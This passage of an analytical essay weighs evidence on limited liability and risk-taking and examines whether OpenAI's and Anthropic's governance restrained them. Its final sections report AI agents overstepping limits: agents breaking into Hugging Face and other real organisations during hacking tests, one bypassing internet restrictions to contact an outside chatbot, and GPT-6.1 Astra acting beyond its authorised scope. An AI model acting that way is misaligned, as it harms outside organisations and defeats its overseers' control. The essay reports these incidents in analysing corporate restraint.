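The extra risk might still have been worthwhile if it had financed useful new technology. In a short summary of the research, Koudijs and colleagues describe a check on about 1,000 manufacturers in the 1870 census. Firms were more likely to use steam power, which needed a large investment, in counties with more bank capital, but it made no difference whether those banks' presidents had married before or after the law changed. This counts a little against Easterbrook and Fischel's argument that limited liability helps to finance innovation, though steam engines were no longer experimental by 1870.

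Of these studies, this one gives the most support to LoPucki's proposal to make controllers liable, because it suggests that people who run a company take more care when they could lose property outside it.

### Companies that owe money to lenders

The evidence on lenders is more mixed. Eisdorfer (2008), in *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms*, used 40 years of data to study how companies invest when uncertainty rises. Healthy companies usually invest less then, because they can learn more by waiting. Eisdorfer found that distressed companies invested more, and that their investments created less value when uncertainty was high. Both findings are consistent with risk-shifting. The main weakness is that he inferred the companies' taste for risk from how much they invested and did not observe how risky each project was.

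In *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, Gilje (2016) studied oil and gas companies, whose projects he could observe more directly. Exploratory wells often find nothing, while wells in a proven field are much safer. Companies moved towards the safer wells as they came closer to financial distress. The shift was strongest among companies with bank loans and debt due soon, whose lenders had the most power over them. But the study covers only one industry, where lenders can fairly easily tell a safe project from a risky one.

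The two results may both be right, because a company approaching distress has different incentives from one already in distress. Suppose a company owes 100 and can take a gamble that is equally likely to raise the value of its assets by 30 or lower it by 50, an average loss of 10. If the assets are worth 150 before the gamble, the owners get 50 by refusing it and an average of 40 by taking it, so they refuse. If the assets are worth only 90, the owners get nothing by refusing and an average of 10 by taking the gamble, so they accept.

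Lenders also have time to act while a company is only approaching distress. They can refuse to renew a short-term loan or use a covenant to demand safer investments. Once the company is in severe distress, these threats matter less to owners who expect to lose everything anyway.

Akey and Appel found that the companies closest to distress cut precautions against pollution the most, whereas Gilje found that oil companies became more careful with their lenders' money as their difficulties grew. This contrast supports the argument that lenders can protect themselves from risk-shifting much better than strangers can, although the two studies cover different industries and kinds of risk.

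### Founders and venture funds

Research on venture capital has measured incentives better than behaviour. In *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, Hall and Woodward (2010) calculated what founders of venture-backed companies had earned over about 20 years. Most founders received nothing when their company was sold or listed, but a few made more than $1 billion, which raised the average to $5.8 million.

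Hall and Woodward then asked what this lottery was worth to a cautious founder when the company started, compared with a safe salary. They assumed a standard level of caution, meaning she would accept an even chance of doubling her wealth only if she risked losing no more than a third of it. The founder who values money at its square root would risk about two thirds. To the more cautious founder, the chance of becoming a founder was worth only slightly more than nothing.

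This supports one assumption of Broughman and Wansley's model, that founders have strong personal reasons to avoid gambling with their companies. But Hall and Woodward measured only what founders were paid. They did not observe whether founders chose safer strategies or whether investors then persuaded them to take more risk. People who start companies despite these odds may also be unusually optimistic, rich or fond of the work, in which case they would need less persuading to take risks.

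According to standard finance theory, investors should earn nothing extra for a risk that they could remove by spreading their money across investments. *The Price of Diversifiable Risk in Venture Capital and Private Equity* (Ewens, Jones and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) nevertheless found that funds with more total risk paid their investors higher returns after fees.

A venture manager's pay depends on a single fund, which exposes the manager to that fund's risk. A manager who dislikes this risk will demand a better price from risky startups, and the fund's investors share the benefit. Venture managers therefore seem to treat risk less as a free option than as something they must be paid to accept.

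The link between risk and returns does not show what managers do after they invest. A manager might negotiate a low price because a startup is risky and then leave its strategy alone, or might press the founder to take even more risk. Comparing venture-backed companies with others would not settle this, because venture capitalists choose companies that could become enormous. A better study would test whether startups took more risk after their investors' incentives changed suddenly, for instance because an unrelated investment in the same fund failed.

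### How much of this applies to AI developers

The pollution study applies best to small AI developers. Akey and Appel found the effect in subsidiaries that might be unable to pay for a cleanup, and the average cleanup in their study cost far less than the losses people fear from AI. Anthropic could easily pay for an accident of that size. A developer with little cash is more like those subsidiaries, especially if a richer parent owns it.

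The 15% to 17% fall in precautions cannot be applied directly to spending on AI safety, because the Supreme Court did not give parent companies complete protection from liability and a separate federal law still regulated how working plants disposed of their waste. Where AI developers face weaker regulation than chemical plants, a change in liability could matter more to them. But a developer that sells to cautious businesses may pay for a lot of testing regardless of the law.

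The New England bankers are the best comparison for founders who control their companies, because they made the decisions themselves and knew what they stood to lose. But the laws changed how much property bankers could protect outside their banks, so the study is more relevant to a founder who has already sold a lot of stock than to one whose wealth is still in the company.

None of the evidence deals with a harm as unfamiliar as a catastrophe caused by AI. Chemical companies could look at what other companies had paid for cleanups, and bankers had seen banks fail, but AI developers have no such record to learn from. Their managers may ignore even a large increase in liability for a catastrophe if they think one is practically impossible, or take precautions that no court would have required if they are already frightened. The carcinogen study suggests that companies respond to a danger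 once scientists have identified it, but AI developers do much of the work of identifying AI's dangers themselves.

OpenAI and Anthropic have paused work and delayed releases somewhat to their own disadvantage, which is more direct evidence of how AI developers behave. These decisions do not show what the companies would have done if their owners had had more to lose.

### A test on AI developers

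A convincing test would compare safety spending before and after a change in liability law, and also track spending that the change did not affect. This second measure is needed because developers' budgets are growing so fast that safety spending would probably rise even without the change.

It would be difficult to find a comparison group among AI developers. Akey and Appel had thousands of plants in different regions, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. A state law that makes these companies liable for harm to the state's residents may affect all of them. Even if a law applied to only two of five developers, those two would have the largest increases in spending one time in ten by chance alone, because there are ten ways to choose two companies from five. Researchers normally want that probability to be below one in 20.

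Researchers could instead compare different safety measures at the same developer. For example, a new law might make developers strictly liable for cyberattacks that criminals carry out with their models, but not for biological attacks. If spending on safeguards against cyberattacks then rose from $200 million to $320 million, while spending on biological safeguards rose from $200 million to $260 million, the estimated effect of the law would be $60 million, the difference between the two increases. A famous cyberattack in the same year would distort this estimate, so the researchers would need data from several developers over several years.

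They would also have to decide what counts as safety spending. A company can describe almost any work on a model's reliability as safety research, and will be more tempted to do so if politicians are watching. The computing power used for agreed safety tests, the time outside testers get before a release, and the number of serious flaws still present afterwards would be harder to manipulate.

Another approach is to look at what companies invent. Galasso and Luo studied medical devices and found that product lawsuits appear to lead firms to develop safer ones. A similar study of AI could examine whether developers produced more new safeguards for the uses in which lawsuits had become more likely, though they might keep many of those safeguards secret.

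Share prices could show what investors thought of a change in the law. In Akey and Appel's study, shares in the parent companies that gained most from the ruling did about 1% better than others around the Supreme Court hearing, but not when the court announced its decision. For a company worth $1.1 trillion, 1% would be $11 billion. But Anthropic's share price has swung so widely since its listing that a 1% move would be very hard to connect to a court case.

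Even a clear increase in safety spending after a new liability law would show only that developers respond to liability, not that limited liability makes them take more risk. Testing the effect of the limit itself would require a law that changes how much owners could lose, for instance by making controllers liable for unpaid damages or requiring more insurance. If limited liability does increase risk-taking, such a law should increase precautions against disasters most at the developers that would have been least able to pay the damages. It should hardly change precautions against small accidents, because all the developers could already pay for the damage those cause.

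## Whether mission-driven forms held when restraint was costly

No legislature has yet run that experiment, but OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their own rules several times since 2023, and both have had to decide whether to slow down when it would cost them money. These decisions give some idea of how much a nonprofit board, a profit cap or a trust can restrain a company once its investors and staff have a great deal to lose.

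### OpenAI's board against its staff

In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying they had lost confidence in him. They had the legal power to do this, no duty to increase investors' profits, and no shareholders who could vote them out. Altman nevertheless returned as chief executive five days later.

After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held stakes in a company worth more than $80 billion. According to Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Two of the directors then resigned.

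The threat worked because Microsoft could have employed the same people to do much the same work. The board could destroy OpenAI, but it could not stop the research, which could have continued at Microsoft without the nonprofit having any say over it. Directors who cared only about safety might reasonably have given in, like the board in Weiss's example that releases a less safe product because the alternative is to close. The reversal therefore shows that the directors' legal power over the company was of little use without the staff, not that they were weak or greedy.

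It is less clear that this was a test of restraint. The board did not say it was stopping a particular dangerous project, and Fried and Reiter say only that it acted "apparently in part for safety-related reasons". The episode is better evidence about whether the board could enforce a decision that most of the staff opposed. In May 2024 two leaders of OpenAI's safety work quit, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that OpenAI had more to do and was committed to doing it.

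### The end of the profit cap

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which ended the profit cap. OpenAI said that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would own about 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%, with employees and other investors owning the remaining 47%. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. (Later sales of new shares reduce these percentages.)

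The change had opposite effects on the investors and the nonprofit. In the earlier example, the company could choose between a sure return of $20 per dollar invested and a gamble with a 10% chance of $500. The table compares a cap of 100 with giving 74% of the shares to investors and 26% to the nonprofit.

| | Sure return | Gamble, average | Smallest chance of success at which the gamble pays better |
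|---|---|---|---|
| Investors, with the cap | $20 | $10 | 20% |
| Nonprofit, with the cap | $0 | $40 | Any chance at all |
| Investors, with shares | $14.80 | $37 | 4% |
| Nonprofit, with shares | $5.20 | $13 | 4% |

Without the cap, investors have much more reason to want long shots, while the nonprofit has less because it now earns something from a moderate success. The warrant partly restores the nonprofit's reason to want them, since it pays only after enormous growth. Still, the nonprofit, which has final authority over safety, no longer holds the most option-like claim on the company.

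The nonprofit also gave up most of its gains in the extreme outcome that OpenAI designed the cap for. In this example, it does better with 26% of the shares unless the company returns more than about $135 per dollar invested. Above that, it would have done better under the cap, because it would have received all of each further dollar instead of 26 cents. With a cap of 9 times the investment, closer to what later investors accepted, that threshold falls to about $12.

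The timing is also suggestive, because the cap ended at about the time it might have started to cost some investors a lot of money. Employees sold shares in 2023 at a price that valued OpenAI at $29 billion, and by October 2025 it was worth about $500 billion, roughly 17 times as much. Ignoring the effect of new shares, any investors who joined at the earlier price with a single-digit cap would already have reached it. The cap would have cost them nothing while OpenAI was small.

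The nonprofit kept considerable formal powers. Fried and Reiter explain that it appoints every director of the company, can veto major transactions, and can use its own committee to block any action relating to safety and security. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must ignore investors' interests, which is a stricter duty than the balancing of interests that Delaware law normally requires of a public benefit corporation.

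However, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. A director who has just approved a launch for the company is unlikely to veto it for the Foundation. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Fried said that Altman had selected the current board himself and that its members were no more constrained than the directors of 2023. He did not expect them to do anything "crazy" soon. Fried worries that guardians may hurt investors, but people who fear that OpenAI will be reckless could worry, from the same facts, that the guardians will not restrain it. The staff can also still leave, and they now hold shares with uncapped returns.

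### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made its best-known promise of restraint in a policy, which is easier to change than a company's charter. It published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a Substack essay, quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models become more powerful faster than Anthropic can develop the necessary safeguards. One critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the sirens.

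The third version took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause sets a developer back most in a close race. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, that is also when developers have the strongest reason to cut corners, so the pledge lapsed where it would have been most useful.

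Anthropic argued in its defence that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued. That may be true, but it also shows why a public purpose is a poor guarantee of restraint. Directors who believe their rivals are more dangerous can conclude that the long-term benefit of humanity requires them to keep going, and trustees with the same purpose can agree. Directors who cared only about profit would have made the same decision, so the rewrite does not show which motive mattered more.

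The policy change shows that Anthropic's promise was weaker than the comparison with Ulysses suggested. Anthropic could rewrite its policy at any time, while Ulysses' crew had orders to ignore him until the ship was past the sirens. The Long-Term Benefit Trust did not prevent the change. Its main formal power is to choose directors, so it would have had to find directors who would rather pause than keep competing.

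### Voting control after the listing

Before it listed in November 2026, Anthropic divided its common stock into five classes, which separate voting rights from economic rights. The table draws on Financial Express, The Tech Portal and Mowshowitz.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
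| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds a single share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust, which holds a single share | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Generally none | Yes |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority decides. Any four founders can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues. The arrangement ends about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

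This control far exceeds the founders' financial stake. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts Dario Amodei's holding at about 2% of the company. Judging by the prospectus, all seven founders together hold roughly a tenth, including some stock options. Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, complained in The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) that such founders are "accountable to themselves".

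The $20 billion safety measure from the earlier example would leave the owners of a $1.5 trillion company $5 billion worse off. Founders with a tenth of the shares would bear $500 million of this, and if they gave away 80% of their wealth, as Anthropic's have pledged to do, only $100 million would come out of what they kept. They could afford to adopt the measure against other shareholders' wishes. But they would also bear only a tenth of the shareholders' loss if the company failed, so they have little financial reason to be careful either. Their decisions will depend mostly on their beliefs, including their beliefs about their rivals.

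The Trust's board majority is less secure than it looks because one of its four appointments requires the consent of a board committee that the founders control. Jesse Fried, who studied both companies with Reiter, told the New York Times (in an article reprinted by The Irish Times) that this committee could help overrule the Trust's choice. He said the changes had "watered down" the Trust, but he did not think they fundamentally changed how Anthropic is governed.

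The seventh seat matters most if the trustees and founders disagree. The Trust can choose three directors freely and the founders' votes decide another three, so neither side has a majority without the seventh. The Trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would need four directors willing to do it. The Los Angeles Times describes the outcome of such a dispute as one of the murkier parts of the arrangement.

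The backgrounds of the trustees and their appointees also matter. The Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health, and trustee Ben Bernanke once led the US Federal Reserve. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the two members of the board's safety and risk committee as Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic stresses Narasimhan's experience of bringing more than 35 medicines through approval, which is useful for releasing dangerous products carefully. But Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Such trustees might be good at spotting conflicts of interest but still depend on the founders to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

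The listing documents give directors some legal protection if they choose restraint. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning that the company may make decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests". UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports another warning in the prospectus, that the interests of the founders and the Trust may differ from those of other shareholders. An investor who read these warnings before buying shares would find it harder to claim that Anthropic had misled them if it delayed a profitable model, but nobody could use the warnings to demand restraint.

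### Whether investors can still override the Trust

The lawyers who helped design the Trust wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that shareholders would need an increasingly large majority to override it as Anthropic gained experience and its technology became more powerful. Fried and Reiter call this override power a "kill switch" because shareholders could use it to end the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed.

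Outside investors now appear unable to use this power alone. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. If ending the Trust took 75% of the votes and the ordinary percentages applied, public shareholders could not reach 75% without the founders, who hold 50.1%. The founders would need another 24.9 points, or about half of everyone else's votes. The employees' Class E shares seem to exist partly for such votes, so the real calculation would differ, but the founders' votes would still be needed.

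This partly answers the earlier criticism in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, because Amazon, Google and the pension funds now have much less power to overrule the Trust. But the founders, whom the Trust might most need to restrain, could still ask the staff to help them end it if they wanted to release a model and the trustees' directors refused.

Mowshowitz explains that employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so the staff would not vote only for their own gain. But like founders who pledge their wealth, they may accept bigger gambles so that there is more to give away.

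After the founders' share expires, the board will divide into three groups that stand for election in different years, according to The Standard. This makes a sudden takeover harder. The expiry should also give the Trust more power than it has today, because the founders could no longer outvote everyone else. But if Anthropic makes its most dangerous decisions within the next few years, the founders will still be in control.

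### The warning from Ben & Jerry's

Most critics of these structures fear that the guardians will do too little. Fried and Reiter, whose main example is an ice cream company, argue that guardians may also do too much and harm both the investors and the mission.

When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". For about 20 years, the two sides settled disputes privately. In July 2021 the independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several US states sold their Unilever investments, customers organised boycotts, and the directors and Unilever sued each other. Fried and Reiter say Unilever lost billions of dollars in market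 value, far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth.

The directors did not get what they wanted either. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. In 2025 Unilever separated off its ice cream business, which left the directors with no power over Unilever itself.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors who dismissed Altman nearly destroyed the investors' stakes and then lost their seats. Some safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter therefore recommend a kill switch like the one in Anthropic's earlier design, because guardians who know that investors can remove them will probably avoid a fight they would lose.

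These are only two cases, and it is hard to say what would have happened in either without the guardians. Unilever's share price also moved for reasons unrelated to Israel. At OpenAI, nobody knows whether safety would have been better if the board had not fired Altman, or whether researchers who left to start their own companies made AI development more dangerous overall.

The two cases also support a different explanation, that the guardians failed because they could announce a decision but not enforce it. Unilever could still give the licensee what it needed, and OpenAI's staff could take their skills to Microsoft. On this reading, the guardians had too little power, and a kill switch would leave them with even less. It would prevent a public battle mainly by making them give way earlier.

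Which explanation is better depends on what guardians are for. If most investors, founders and trustees have good judgment about AI safety, then a trustee who is about to do something that almost everyone opposes is probably mistaken, and a kill switch is sensible. But the reason to have guardians at all is that investors may systematically undervalue harm to strangers. If they do, a large majority of them may oppose the trustees for that reason.

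### The pauses of 2026

The strongest evidence that mission-driven companies will accept some cost comes from the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run of that type of training on hold until 28 August.

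A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that an agent in a training run had got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

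Anthropic also slowed down. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by practising tasks.

These decisions are evidence that AI companies sometimes give up speed for safety. Pausing training is a bigger step than delaying a launch, because it can also hold back the next model. But the decisions came after the companies' own systems had misbehaved, in most cases publicly, so an owner who cared only about money might have wanted them too.

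A rough calculation suggests that a short pause could benefit Anthropic's owners even if it reduced the chance of ruin only slightly. The company's revenue grew by 47% to almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the same growth rate, it would reach about $25 billion in the next quarter, and a pause that delayed all growth by four weeks would reduce that by about $2.8 billion. This loss is about 0.25% of the company's $1.1 trillion value at listing, so the owners would gain if the pause cut the chance of ruin by more than about 0.25 percentage points. If later losses made the pause four times as expensive, a cut of about one percentage point would still be enough. Anthropic paused only part of its training, which should have cost less.

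The fault in GPT-6.1 Astra was also a commercial problem. A business that asks an AI agent to tidy its accounts does not want it to change customer records, and it can refuse to buy an unreliable product. OpenAI therefore had reason to hold the model back even if the nonprofit had no power. The commercial cost of doing so may also have been temporary, since Mowshowitz was soon looking ahead to a version called 6.2.

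Meta is a useful comparison because it is an ordinary corporation with no trust or nonprofit above its board. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta had held back one of its Muse models over safety and security, although its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down. Meta had also recently learned how much safety problems can cost. According to The Straits Times, it agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the subject.

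Meta's delay suggests that public incidents, legal risk or concern for its reputation may lead a company of any form to hold back a model. The comparison is loose because Zuckerberg was describing his own company's motives, and any company with a late product may prefer to say that it was being careful. Meta's form is also unusual, because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can ignore impatient investors much as Anthropic's founders can. But if Meta would have delayed its model whatever its form, similar decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic cannot by themselves show that a mission-driven form made the difference.

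### What would count as a real test

On the day Anthropic listed, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message quoted by Hindustan Times. He added that the money from the listing strengthened the company's resolve.

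Taken literally, Amodei's statement goes further than the February policy, which allows Anthropic to keep going when a rival is close behind. It also goes further than the prospectus as Mowshowitz reads it, in which Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's business will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Amodei is right that a company with plenty of cash can more easily say no to investors. But he is the person his promise is meant to bind, and Anthropic has already withdrawn one promise to pause.

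Investors do not seem to have expected much costly restraint. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, told the New York Times that the company would choose safety over money. Investment managers had called him repeatedly before the listing, but few asked about the company's governance. They may have accepted the arrangement. But buyers who expected the Trust to give up hundreds of billions of dollars would presumably have asked more about it.

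A decision tests a mission-driven form only if the owners and the public have clearly different interests in it. For the $1.5 trillion company in the earlier example, that meant a safety measure costing between $15 billion and $50 billion. A pause of a few weeks after an embarrassing break-in probably costs far less. The evidence would be stronger if the company acted before an accident had made caution popular, and while a close competitor carried on.

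The evidence that mission-driven forms hold would be stronger still if the founders or staff wanted to go ahead, the guardians refused, and the guardians were still in office a year later. OpenAI's directors got as far as refusing in 2023. Anthropic's trustees have not publicly refused, so nobody knows whether the founders would accept a refusal or try to end the Trust.

Outsiders would also need records from before the decision, including what the company thought a delay would cost, how dangerous it thought the model was, and who argued for what. Otherwise a company could describe an ordinary technical delay as a sacrifice. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators, who could provide some of this evidence if they are free to publish what they see.

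The absence of open conflict between the trustees and the founders would prove little, because the founders may drop dangerous plans that they expect the trustees to resist, or the trustees may approve whatever the founders propose. Board papers could help distinguish these cases. If they showed that managers had abandoned a profitable release because they expected the trustees to replace directors who voted for it, that would be good evidence that the Trust restrains the company, even though it had never used its power.
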